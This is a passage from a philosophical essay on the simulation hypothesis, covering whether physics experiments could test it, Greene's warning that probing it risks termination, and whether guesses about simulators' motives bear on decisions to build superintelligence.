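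Faizal and colleagues offer some evidence for their truth predicate, such as the fact that no algorithm can decide in general whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. By Redden's reasoning, this limits what physicists can predict, but it doesn't show that any actual material does something a computer couldn't imitate step by step. To rule out a simulation, physicists would have to find a physical process that solves an undecidable problem in getting from one moment to the next, and nobody has found one. Step 4 therefore assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove.

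Even discovering such a process might not be enough. All the measurements people have ever made form a finite list, and a computer can produce any finite list, by storing it if necessary.

Undecidability has also led to nearly the opposite conclusion. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) argues that an AI can't compute certain facts about how it is being simulated, and conjectures that proving our universe is a simulation is an undecidable problem. If the conjecture is right, it rules out a general proof, but we could still find strong evidence.

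### What convincing appearances cost

Bostrom can answer all of these disproofs by saying that simulators need only produce appearances that convince us. Some computer games already create their landscapes as the player explores them. He thinks superintelligent simulators could do the same for a laboratory, and could alter instrument readings and data files if necessary. Our own brains produce convincing appearances every night in dreams, which we take to be real even though they are full of absurdities and we have waking life to compare them with.

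I think this reply works, but it means physics experiments can't support Bostrom any more than they can refute him. An observation changes the probability of a hypothesis only if it is more or less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If simulators can and do make everything look as it would in an unsimulated world, no physics experiment will come out differently because of them. We would find a grid in the cosmic rays only if the simulators were careless or wanted us to find it.

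He accepts the same consequence for people who say they have seen glitches in the world. He thinks that even if we live in a simulation, the most likely explanation of such a report is a hallucination, a false memory or a fraud.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder calls the simulation hypothesis unscientific. Hossenfelder (2021) objects to the claim that an intelligent being programmed the universe, but not to the bare idea that the universe is some kind of computation. In an earlier post, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Reversible Simulations*, she wrote that finding consistent explanations for our observations is difficult, and that "the programmer did it" explains nothing. In the same post, which Aaronson also quotes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, she calls the hypothesis a bold claim about the laws of nature. According to Futurism,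 she thinks believers make very big assumptions about which natural laws a computer can reproduce, and don't explain how it would work.

The disproofs above strengthen her charge. When a search finds no grid, defenders can reply that the simulators must have used a better method. When a full simulation turns out to need too much energy, they can reply that the simulators must have simulated less. If somebody showed that nature does things no computer can do, they could reply that the simulators must have faked the measurements. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but anyone ready to give all of them has decided in advance that nothing will count against the hypothesis. A new theory of gravity has to reproduce everything the old one got right and can still fail at the next measurement, but the simulation hypothesis can't fail this way because its defenders take all their predictions from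 whatever physics currently says.

The point about natural laws is also good. Beane and colleagues admit that physicists have not yet been able to put the weak nuclear force or gravity on a grid. Someone who answers that simulators would fake the results has to explain how the fakes stay consistent, for instance when two laboratories analyse the same moon rock thirty years apart. Bostrom says that a superintelligence could patch any inconsistencies as they arose. Perhaps it could, but Hossenfelder objects to just this kind of unexplained ability.

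Bostrom's first answer is that some possible observations would show that we live in a simulation. The simulators could make a window pop up in front of you to tell you so and offer more information, or they could lift you out into their own world. His own reasoning about glitches implies that a window only you saw would more probably be a hallucination. Being lifted out would be much more convincing, but you couldn't tell whether the new world was itself a simulation, as Greene points out, borrowing a remark from the philosopher Robert Nozick.

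So the hypothesis could be confirmed even though it can't be refuted. Claims that something exists are often like this. Nobody could search the whole universe to rule out another civilization, yet the claim that one exists is meaningful, and a radio signal could confirm it. The simulation hypothesis is a little harder to test, however. Each star we search without success makes other civilizations slightly less likely, but a failed search for simulators is almost no evidence against them if they decide what we find.

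### What our own progress would show

Bostrom's second answer is that we can get indirect evidence. If at least one of his three alternatives is true, anything that makes the first two less likely makes the third more likely. Suppose we discovered a danger on the way to technological maturity that practically no civilization could avoid. That would support the first alternative, that civilizations like ours die out, and make it less likely that we live in a simulation. If we came close to maturity and saw no serious danger ahead, the first alternative would become less likely and the other two more likely.

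For example, say each alternative has a probability of one third, and coming close to maturity is only a tenth as likely under the first as under either of the others. Getting there would then lower the probability of the first to about 5% and raise the probability that we live in a simulation to about 48%. That is a far bigger change than any cosmic-ray detector is likely to produce. Surviving the arrival of superintelligence would presumably be part of this evidence.

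But getting there wouldn't help us choose between the second alternative and the third, because mature civilizations that never run ancestor simulations would get there too. It also might not favour the simulation hypothesis. If simulators tend to stop civilizations that are about to mature, whether to save computing power or for some other reason, then a civilization that gets close is less likely to be simulated. If they stopped nine out of ten before that point and the other numbers stayed the same, the probability that we live in a simulation would fall from 33% to about 8%.

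Birch's objection about evidence from inside a simulation also applies here. If simulators are protecting us, or have chosen a history in which we survive, our survival is evidence about their choices rather than about how civilizations usually fare.

Bostrom doubts that any simple experiment in the near future could settle which alternative is true. He adds that most theoretical science can't be tested that way either, so this is no reason to dismiss a theory. That seems right, but a narrower version of Hossenfelder's charge still holds. Physicists can't refute the hypothesis, and evidence can change its probability only if we make assumptions about what simulators do. This leaves open whether the hypothesis can still guide action.

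### Greene's warning

Some people think we shouldn't try to find out whether we live in a simulation. In *Testing the Simulation Hypothesis*, Edge (2024) gives two reasons why simulators might shut us down: we might use too much of their computing power, or we might learn too much. He thinks the first is not yet urgent, because our computers are nowhere near powerful enough, but that an experiment to expose the simulation would be far easier to carry out.

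The two dangers can overlap. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) considers what would happen if we accurately simulated a number of galaxies ourselves. An intelligent species would probably emerge in them and might start its own simulations, which raises the problem of nesting again. A cosmic-ray detector, by contrast, adds almost nothing to the computing needed to simulate us, so any danger in using one must come from what it finds.

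In a 2019 article in the New York Times, Greene wrote that he hoped nobody would ever run such experiments. His academic paper compares them to Russian roulette. If you don't know whether a gun is loaded, you could find out by pointing it at your head and pulling the trigger. The "boring" result, a click, is weak evidence that it isn't loaded. The "shocking" result proves that it was, but you are dead. A probe that finds nothing gives similarly weak evidence that we aren't simulated, and one that succeeds may kill us, for the following reasons:

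1. If we live in a simulation, it may well be one that researchers are running to learn how history would have gone under different conditions.
2. Proof that we are simulated would change the course of our history in a way that couldn't happen at the basement level.
3. The simulation would then be useless for their research, and they might end it.
4. Termination would be many times worse than the knowledge would be good.

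He makes an exception for simulations designed to study what people do when they find out. Greene and Bostrom both argue that philosophical arguments for the hypothesis are also safe, because people at the basement level would think of the same arguments and draw the same conclusions.

Saying that a probe will almost certainly find nothing does not justify running it. The knowledge and the danger both come only with success, so a low chance of success reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion. Suppose a discovery would be worth 1 unit, and there is a 10% chance that simulators would respond to it by ending the world, which would be a thousand times as bad as the discovery would be good. The expected value of success is then 1 − 100, or −99, however unlikely success is.

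Greene gives the boring result almost no value, but it could still make the experiment worthwhile, because mapping the directions of cosmic rays also teaches us about astrophysics. If the chance of exposing the simulation is one in ten thousand, the expected loss in this example is about a hundredth of the value of the discovery, and ordinary astrophysics might well be worth that. If termination is a million times as bad as the discovery is good, the expected loss is about 10 times the value of the discovery, and the astrophysics probably isn't worth the risk.

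The second set of numbers also creates a problem for Greene. A detector would reveal a grid whether or not anyone was looking for one, so his reasoning would count against much ordinary physics as well as deliberate tests of the simulation hypothesis.

### Whether simulators would mind

The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Andrew Latham think we can go ahead with probes. They give a series of replies to Greene, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones fail.

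They start by assuming that simulators care only about what happens in unsimulated worlds. If simulation is common enough for us to be in one, there are probably several levels of it, and our simulators may be simulated themselves. With an unsimulated basement level and two simulated levels above it, they put the chance that our simulators are in the basement at 50%, and this chance falls as the number of levels grows. It falls much faster if every civilization runs many simulations, because nearly all simulated worlds are then at the level furthest from the basement. Simulators who suspect that they are simulated would have good reason to want to know what happens when people find out that they are. They might even end simulations whose inhabitants seem unlikely ever to find out.

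This reply depends on nesting. If simulators usually prevent nesting, as Bostrom suggests they may, most simulators are at the basement level. But they might not know this, and that uncertainty is enough to make them curious.

If simulators care only about unsimulated worlds, though, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham argue that discovering we are simulated would change very little. There would still be trees, wars and a changing climate, and a climate scientist would have no reason to switch to studying simulations. Most people may already believe that somebody created the world. If the simulators want to know whether a civilization like ours solves climate change, their data would still be good.

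This seems to me the weakest of the replies. Most religious believers don't think the creator is a research team that might lose interest. Proof that we had such a creator could well affect how people save, vote and have children, and nobody knows by how much.

Even if discovering that we live in a simulation had large social effects, people at the basement level could also come to believe that they are simulated, through a faulty experiment or a fluke result. Simulators who wanted to know how those people would react could find out by watching us, because the social effects of a discovery depend on what people believe, not on whether they are right. This reply fails only if the simulators care how unsimulated civilizations develop but not what those civilizations would do after a mistake they could easily make.

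The remaining worry is that a probe might push the simulation into a state its programmers hadn't planned for, so that it crashed or its laws of nature changed. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham answer that this would be terrible programming, and that bad programs can fail anywhere. If anything, programmers would have taken special care to test how the simulation handles probes.

A rule against any action with a remote chance of catastrophe can't help us decide whether to run probes, because running them and not running them both carry such a chance. A probe might destroy the world, but the simulators might also be waiting for a probe and end the world if nobody runs one.

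This defeats an appeal to mere possibility, but Greene can still compare the two dangers and argue for waiting. If we are in a simulation, the simulators have kept it running for thousands of years while nobody proved it was one, so they have evidently tolerated ignorance so far. We have no such evidence that they tolerate discovery. We can also run a postponed probe later, but we can't undo a successful one. These considerations are slight, and they favour delay more than a permanent ban.

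### Simulators who see it coming

Scott Alexander's *Don't Fear The Simulators*, on Slate Star Codex, replies to Greene's newspaper article. Alexander argues that simulators could react to our discovery only if something were monitoring our world and understood what it saw. Such a monitor would know about the experiments long in advance, since "it probably reads the New York Times". If the simulators cared about the result, they could correct the flaw in the simulation or make the apparatus give the wrong reading. Greene's argument therefore requires simulators who could create a universe and notice the moment we find out, but couldn't act on a warning published years earlier.

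Alexander adds that simulators probably run thousands or millions of worlds, and we can't be the first civilization to think of checking whether we are in a simulation. Probably every civilization reaches this stage, including the real one that ours is meant to resemble. If simulators ended every world that reached it, they would never see what happens afterward.

Greene objected to other kinds of interference because they would make a simulation irrelevant to the simulators' research. Faking a probe's result would make the simulation more relevant, because a sound probe at the basement level finds nothing. Making ours find nothing too would keep our history closer to the one the simulators want to study.

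Chalmers thinks most simulations run unobserved, which would undermine Alexander's starting point. But simulators who aren't watching wouldn't notice a discovery until they came back to look at the results. A tripwire would be dangerous if it could recognize a discovery and end the simulation but couldn't do anything subtler. A programmer might write one, but the combination is odd, because recognizing that a civilization has truly found out takes far more intelligence than altering a few numbers in a data file.

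If Alexander is right that competent simulators would fake the result of a probe, we should expect a negative result whether or not they exist. This makes probes less informative and therefore safer. Bostrom finds this reassuring, since he thinks we probably shouldn't run a probe that could work. He says something similar about trying to hack the simulation, which he compares to smashing two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion. He considers the attempt foolish because it can't work, and thinks a method that could work would be even more foolish to try.

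Alexander takes the danger of using too much computing power more seriously, but he thinks that by the time we need to worry about it, we will have superintelligences to advise us. Their advice would be some help in deciding whether to run ancestor simulations, but it would come too late to help us decide whether to build the first superintelligence.

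## Whether an untestable claim about unknown simulators can guide action

A superintelligence might reason about simulators better than we do, but it couldn't see them either. Critics of arguments like Greene's think that this makes the simulation hypothesis useless for decisions about AI. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We can't observe the simulators, if there are any.
2. So we can't learn what they would reward or punish.
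3. So for every reason they might give us to restrain AI, there is an equally good reason to hasten it.
4. Therefore, the simulation hypothesis gives us no guidance about AI.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. The hypothesis can change our choice only if the simulated worlds favour one option on balance, and the third step denies that they do. This is a claim about what simulators want, and it doesn't follow from Hossenfelder's complaint that no observation could refute the hypothesis. Someone could agree with her completely and still think that simulators, if they exist, are more likely to dislike superintelligence than to want it.

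### Testability and guidance

A claim that nobody can test may still affect a decision. Suppose a ship is about to leave for a galaxy so distant that, because the universe is expanding, no signal sent after arrival will ever reach Earth. The engineers think there is a one-in-ten chance that a seal will fail on arrival and kill everyone aboard, and a better seal costs very little. They should replace the seal, even though nobody on Earth could ever find out whether it held, because they know what a failure would do and how to make one less likely.

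Even an easily tested claim about simulators may not help anyone decide whether to build superintelligence. Suppose people who already believe in simulators disagree about whether the simulators stored the northern sky at a lower resolution than the southern sky. A telescope could settle the dispute within a year, but neither answer would help with the decision, because neither has anything to do with what the simulators want.

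The engineers have an advantage over us because they have tested many similar seals on Earth, which gives them good evidence for their estimate of one in ten. If we have comparable evidence about simulators, the third step is wrong. If we don't, the critics may be right, but only because we don't know what simulators' aims are, not because we can't check whether simulators exist.

### The many-gods objection

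Greene reports that the most prominent response to his warning about simulation probes is that it resembles Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should try to believe in God even without sufficient evidence. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose only something finite. Belief therefore has infinite expected value as long as the probability that God exists is above zero.

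The usual reply is that other gods are possible. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, quotes Denis Diderot's remark that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". A god who saves only Muslims would give Islam infinite expected value too. An atheist can propose a god who saves only people without religious beliefs, and any chance at all that this god exists gives atheism infinite expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* also mention a "perverse master", a god who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't.

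It is just as easy to imagine many simulators with different aims. One might end any civilization that builds superintelligence, to save computing power. Another might be the paperclip maximizer in *Our Reality*, which runs worlds like ours to see what superintelligences they produce, and might end a world that had ruled them out. This paperclip maximizer also roughly resembles the god who prefers unbelievers. According to *Our Reality*, it would want simulated people to have the same beliefs about whether they are simulated as unsimulated people do. Presumably it would also want them to make the same decisions about AI, so a civilization that changed its plans to please it would no longer be representative of unsimulated ones.

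Duncan thinks the objection fails if it relies only on the possibility of other gods. He imagines an urn with one white marble and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if you draw a black marble and another wins if you draw the white one. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, but it would be absurd to say the choice doesn't matter. He suggests representing salvation by an arbitrarily large finite number instead. Christianity is then a better bet than atheism, for practical purposes, only if a god who favours Christians is more probable than one who favours sceptics.

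The same calculation works for simulators. Let $s$ be your credence that we live under a simulator who would end us for building superintelligence, and $w$ your credence that we live under one who would end us for refusing. Let $H$ be the loss if a simulator ends our world and $b$ the ordinary benefit of building. Building is worth $b - sH$ and refusing is worth $-wH$, so refusing is better only if

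$$s - w > \frac{b}{H}$$

If $s$ is 0.2% and $w$ is 0.1%, building is still better when termination is a hundred times as bad as superintelligence is good, but refusing is better when termination is ten thousand times as bad. The higher this ratio, the more closely the two credences have to match before the critics can say that they cancel. If termination is a million times as bad, refusing is better once $s$ exceeds $w$ by slightly more than one in a million.

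Greene's defence is similar. He says that his argument, unlike Pascal's, needs only finite stakes, so the bare possibility of an opposite simulator doesn't defeat it. He is right about that, but Duncan also has a more modest objection that applies even when the stakes are finite. If we are too uncertain about God to say whether he exists, we are also too uncertain to say what he requires. Duncan argues that a responsible person shouldn't judge the god who favours Christians to be more probable than the one who favours sceptics. Answering the equivalent objection about AI would require evidence that $s$ is greater than $w$.

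The decision about AI differs from Pascal's wager in one respect. An atheist who ignores all the gods has at least made a choice that most of them don't reward. People who ignore simulators still have to decide whether to build superintelligence, and some possible simulators would punish them either way. Ignoring simulators is therefore no safer than paying attention to them, though critics can claim that it is no more dangerous and saves a lot of effort.

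### When ignorance balances

Philosophers face a similar problem about the distant effects of ordinary actions. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects whom they meet and which children they conceive. Everything those children do is partly a result of your helping her. James Lenman used such effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. As MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* reconstruct his argument, he claims that if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly, and that because we can tell, consequentialism is false.

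Greaves agrees that the actual effects don't cancel. If an act has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average. But she argues that their *expected* value does cancel. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. So the ordinary reason for helping her still decides the matter. As the MIT notes put it, a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. A forum post also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* agrees that we may leave our estimates unchanged, and notes that Greaves thinks we may even be rationally required to.

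Some possibilities about simulators cancel in this way. One simulator might end every world that switches on its first superintelligence on a Tuesday, and another might do the same for Wednesdays. These possibilities are exact counterparts, so together they give no reason to change the date.

Greaves contrasts these simple cases with what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be much better, some reasons to think that the other's would, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but saving lives also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and Greaves says that no remotely plausible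 principle requires us to give a claim and its denial equal probability whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

When someone helps an old lady cross the road, the unforeseeable good and bad effects are equally likely, so they can be ignored. Building superintelligence is more like donating bednets, where there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects, and these can't be assumed to cancel out. Some simulators might want to save computing power and others might want to collect superintelligences. There is no reason to expect the two kinds to be equally common, even if we can't tell which is more common.

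The critics' third step also depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide simulators into those who would stop superintelligence and those who want it, and treat both groups as equally likely, the chance that they would stop it is one half. But suppose we divide them by motive into those who want to save computing power, those who fear what we might build, and those who want to see the result. The first two groups would stop superintelligence, so treating all three as equally likely makes the chance two thirds. Greaves calls this the problem of multiple partitions, and Lenman rejects the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat such possibilities as equally likely. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that we can't defend the principle independently but can't reason about action without it.

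Greaves applies the principle of indifference only to cases with exact counterparts. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. That wouldn't help the critics much, because their third step requires applying the principle more widely than Greaves allows.

She also explores the idea that, in complex cases, rational people should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the earlier example, there is a one-in-three chance that we live in a simulation, building superintelligence is worth 10 at the basement level, and simulators add or subtract 30. Suppose you can say only that the share of simulators who punish building is within 20 percentage points of the share who reward it. Building is then worth between about 4.7 and 8.7, so building is still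 worthwhile even if you don't know which way simulators lean.

If simulators add or subtract 3,000 instead, the value is between about −193 and 207. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless another is better on every probability in the range, so building and refusing are both permissible. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other is better on any probability in the range, so neither building nor refusing is permissible. If the simulators' possible aims cancelled, as the critics argue, the ordinary benefit of building would settle the question whatever the stakes. Under complex cluelessness, that benefit no longer settles the question when the stakes are high.

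### What our own simulations suggest

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson argues that the mere possibility of living in a simulation has implications. He thinks we can make rough guesses about simulators from the simulations people make now and their reasons for making them. For example, engineers who simulate a vibrating airplane wing compute it in more detail where it bends more, because detail takes more computation. Simulators probably limit detail in similar ways.

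The best argument against the claim that simulators' possible motives cancel out rests on the computing resources a simulation uses. Simulators may be historians, aliens or AIs, and they may welcome superintelligence or oppose it, but all of them could use their computers for something else. A civilization that demands much more computation therefore gives every simulator at least a slight reason to stop it, while only some simulators have a reason to want a superintelligence. If their other motives balance, this shared reason favors restraint.

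This asymmetry is real but weak. A restaurant owner pays for ingredients but doesn't want customers to order less, and simulators may likewise not object to a world that uses more computing power. If they created a world like ours, they may have expected it to build large computers and set aside enough capacity. If they didn't, they could still limit its computing or slow it down instead of ending it.

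The size of the asymmetry also matters. Suppose 10% of simulators would end a civilization for building superintelligence and 2% would end one for refusing. In the example above, where termination is a loss of 30, this 8-point difference favours refusing by 0.8, while the chance that we are not simulated favours building by about 6.7. Refusing is better only if the loss from termination exceeds 250.

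Simulators' motives are the other possible source of evidence. Greene's warning about termination relies on assumptions about these motives, which he extrapolates from our own research and programming habits. He calls termination one possibility among many, but thinks it deserves attention because it would be so bad and because current practice suggests it could happen.

Similar evidence can support the opposite conclusion. In his 2019 Slate Star Codex post *Don't Fear The Simulators*, Scott Alexander argues that people who simulate universes have probably thought a lot about whether they are simulated themselves, so they would be interested in what we think about simulation and wouldn't want to destroy us when we start to investigate it. He and Greene disagree about investigating whether we are simulated, but the same difficulty arises with AI. Some of our own programmers run virtual worlds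 to find out how advanced AI systems behave, and simulators with that motive would want us to build advanced AI.

Reducing Suffering's *Thoughts Regarding Simulation Hypothesis* infers from the immense amount of suffering in our world that any simulators either aren't very compassionate or think the ends justify the means. If so, we shouldn't count on them to choose the gentlest way of saving computing power. But such simulators might be just as willing to end a world that refused to build superintelligence, so the inference gives us reason to think termination is more likely without showing what would trigger it.

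The same page mentions simulators who might rerun moral history from many starting points to see which values tend to emerge. It describes this as relatively unlikely, but the example shows how hard it is to derive advice from a simulator's motive. Such simulators might lose interest if a superintelligence fixed our values permanently, or they might be most interested in which values we would give it.

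### Evidence from inside the simulation

All these inferences rely on what we have seen in this world. If we live in a simulation, the programmers we have observed are simulated, and their habits may not be evidence about the people outside. Birch made a similar objection to Bostrom's use of computing estimates, and it applies at least as strongly to motives, because we have to guess at a motive for simulating brains but can measure the number of operations in a brain.

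Greene, following Chalmers, replies to Birch that a simulated hand is still a real hand. That answers the worry about hands, but even if a simulated programmer is a real programmer too, we would still need a reason to think that the simulators resemble her.

If we live in an ancestor simulation, we have some evidence about what the simulators want. By definition, their past at least roughly resembles our present, so they developed from people like us. The evidence is weak, because they may have changed enormously since then, and Greene thinks a mature civilization's moral beliefs are especially difficult to predict.

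If the simulators are aliens, or AIs with no connection to our history, we have almost nothing to go on. Critics might say we should then treat their possible aims as balanced. But in that case the simulators who resemble us, however rare, would determine whether building advanced technology was more likely to be punished or rewarded. Suppose one simulator in ten resembles us, and among those, the ones who would punish building outnumber the ones who would reward it by 20 percentage points. Among all simulators, the difference would be 2 points. To get exact cancellation, the critics have to say that we know nothing even about simulators who share our history. A better argument is that the difference is small and nobody can tell which way it goes.

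### The comparison with theism

Some critics say that the simulation hypothesis is no better supported than belief in a god. A creator who wanted to test our faith, an evil demon or a trickster deity could have made the same world. If the simulators' world has different laws of nature from ours, they also count as supernatural in the ordinary sense. On this view, calling the creator a programmer makes an old idea sound scientific without adding any evidence.

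Greene's partial answer is that the argument for ancestor simulations gives a positive reason to think that simulators exist, because it starts from everyday beliefs about how our own civilization will probably develop. A sceptic who suggests that a demon is deceiving you usually argues only that you can't rule it out. The reason for believing in simulators is still open to all the objections to the simulation argument.

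However, knowing more about why simulators might exist doesn't automatically tell us what they want. Christianity is better off because it has texts presented as reports of what God requires. Duncan gives reasons not to trust them: the Gospels are inconsistent in places, and people who weren't eyewitnesses wrote them decades after the events. But even weak testimony can favor one option over another when they are otherwise equally supported, and we have no testimony about the simulators.

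*Pascal's wager re-examined*, a forum post, uses the probability that we live in a simulation to argue for Christianity. It replaces Pascal's infinite reward with a very large but finite one. But a simulator could equally run a world in which Christians, Muslims or only sceptics go to heaven, so the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager applies here too.

Hanson tries to narrow the range of possible simulators. If they like to play God and reward good behaviour, he says, we should work out which moral views are common among people willing to play God. Such people probably don't value humility highly, for instance, though he admits that people are often inconsistent. The inference is clever, but it is very little help in judging whether these simulators would want us to build superintelligence.

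The clearest difference from theism is that simulators, unlike an all-powerful God, may have limited computing power. Someone who argues from that limit isn't just repeating theology. But they can't also answer every physical objection by saying that the simulators' world may have unlimited resources and completely different laws, because such simulators would be as hard to predict as any god.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

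Suppose a stranger says he comes from outside the simulation and will create $10^{30}$ happy people there if you give him your wallet. Even if you think the chance he is telling the truth is only one in $10^{20}$, the expected number of happy people is ten billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. It arises with finite stakes as well as infinite ones, so avoiding infinite values doesn't protect Greene's argument from it.

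One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig answers the many-gods objection this way in *Pascal's Wager*, where he says that some alternatives to Christianity, such as Odin, are so improbable that we can safely ignore them. A critic who takes the same view of simulators can ignore them without claiming that their possible aims balance out.

The policy works against the stranger, but less clearly against the fear of termination. Even if the chance that we live in a simulation is only 5%, the invented odds used earlier for simulators with tight resources imply a 0.1% chance of termination. That is far too high to ignore for something that would kill everyone. People wear seat belts on short journeys, although the chance of a fatal crash is much less than one in a million. Critics who want to dismiss termination as too improbable need to defend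 much lower numbers.

The policy can also create an imbalance where there was none. Suppose there is one story in which simulators punish us for building superintelligence, with a probability of one in a thousand, and a thousand stories in which they punish us for refusing, each with a probability of one in a million. The totals are equal, but if we ignore every story less likely than one in a hundred thousand, only the story against building remains. The policy therefore favors the side with less detailed stories, because its total probability is split among fewer of them. We can avoid this by adding up the probabilities on each side before ignoring anything, but then we again have to work out how the two sides compare.

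Robin Hanson has suggested a gentler remedy, sometimes called a leverage penalty. If somebody claims that you can affect an enormous number of people, you should lower the claim's probability roughly in proportion to that number, because very few people can be in such an influential position. The stranger's promise of $10^{30}$ lives then gets a probability of at most about one in $10^{30}$, and its expected value falls to about one life. The penalty would also weaken any argument that simulators might reward us by creating vast numbers of people outside the simulation. The argument about termination mainly concerns the eight billion people already here. The penalty hardly weakens it, because anyone close to building a superintelligence would have plenty of ordinary evidence that their decision affects all of them.
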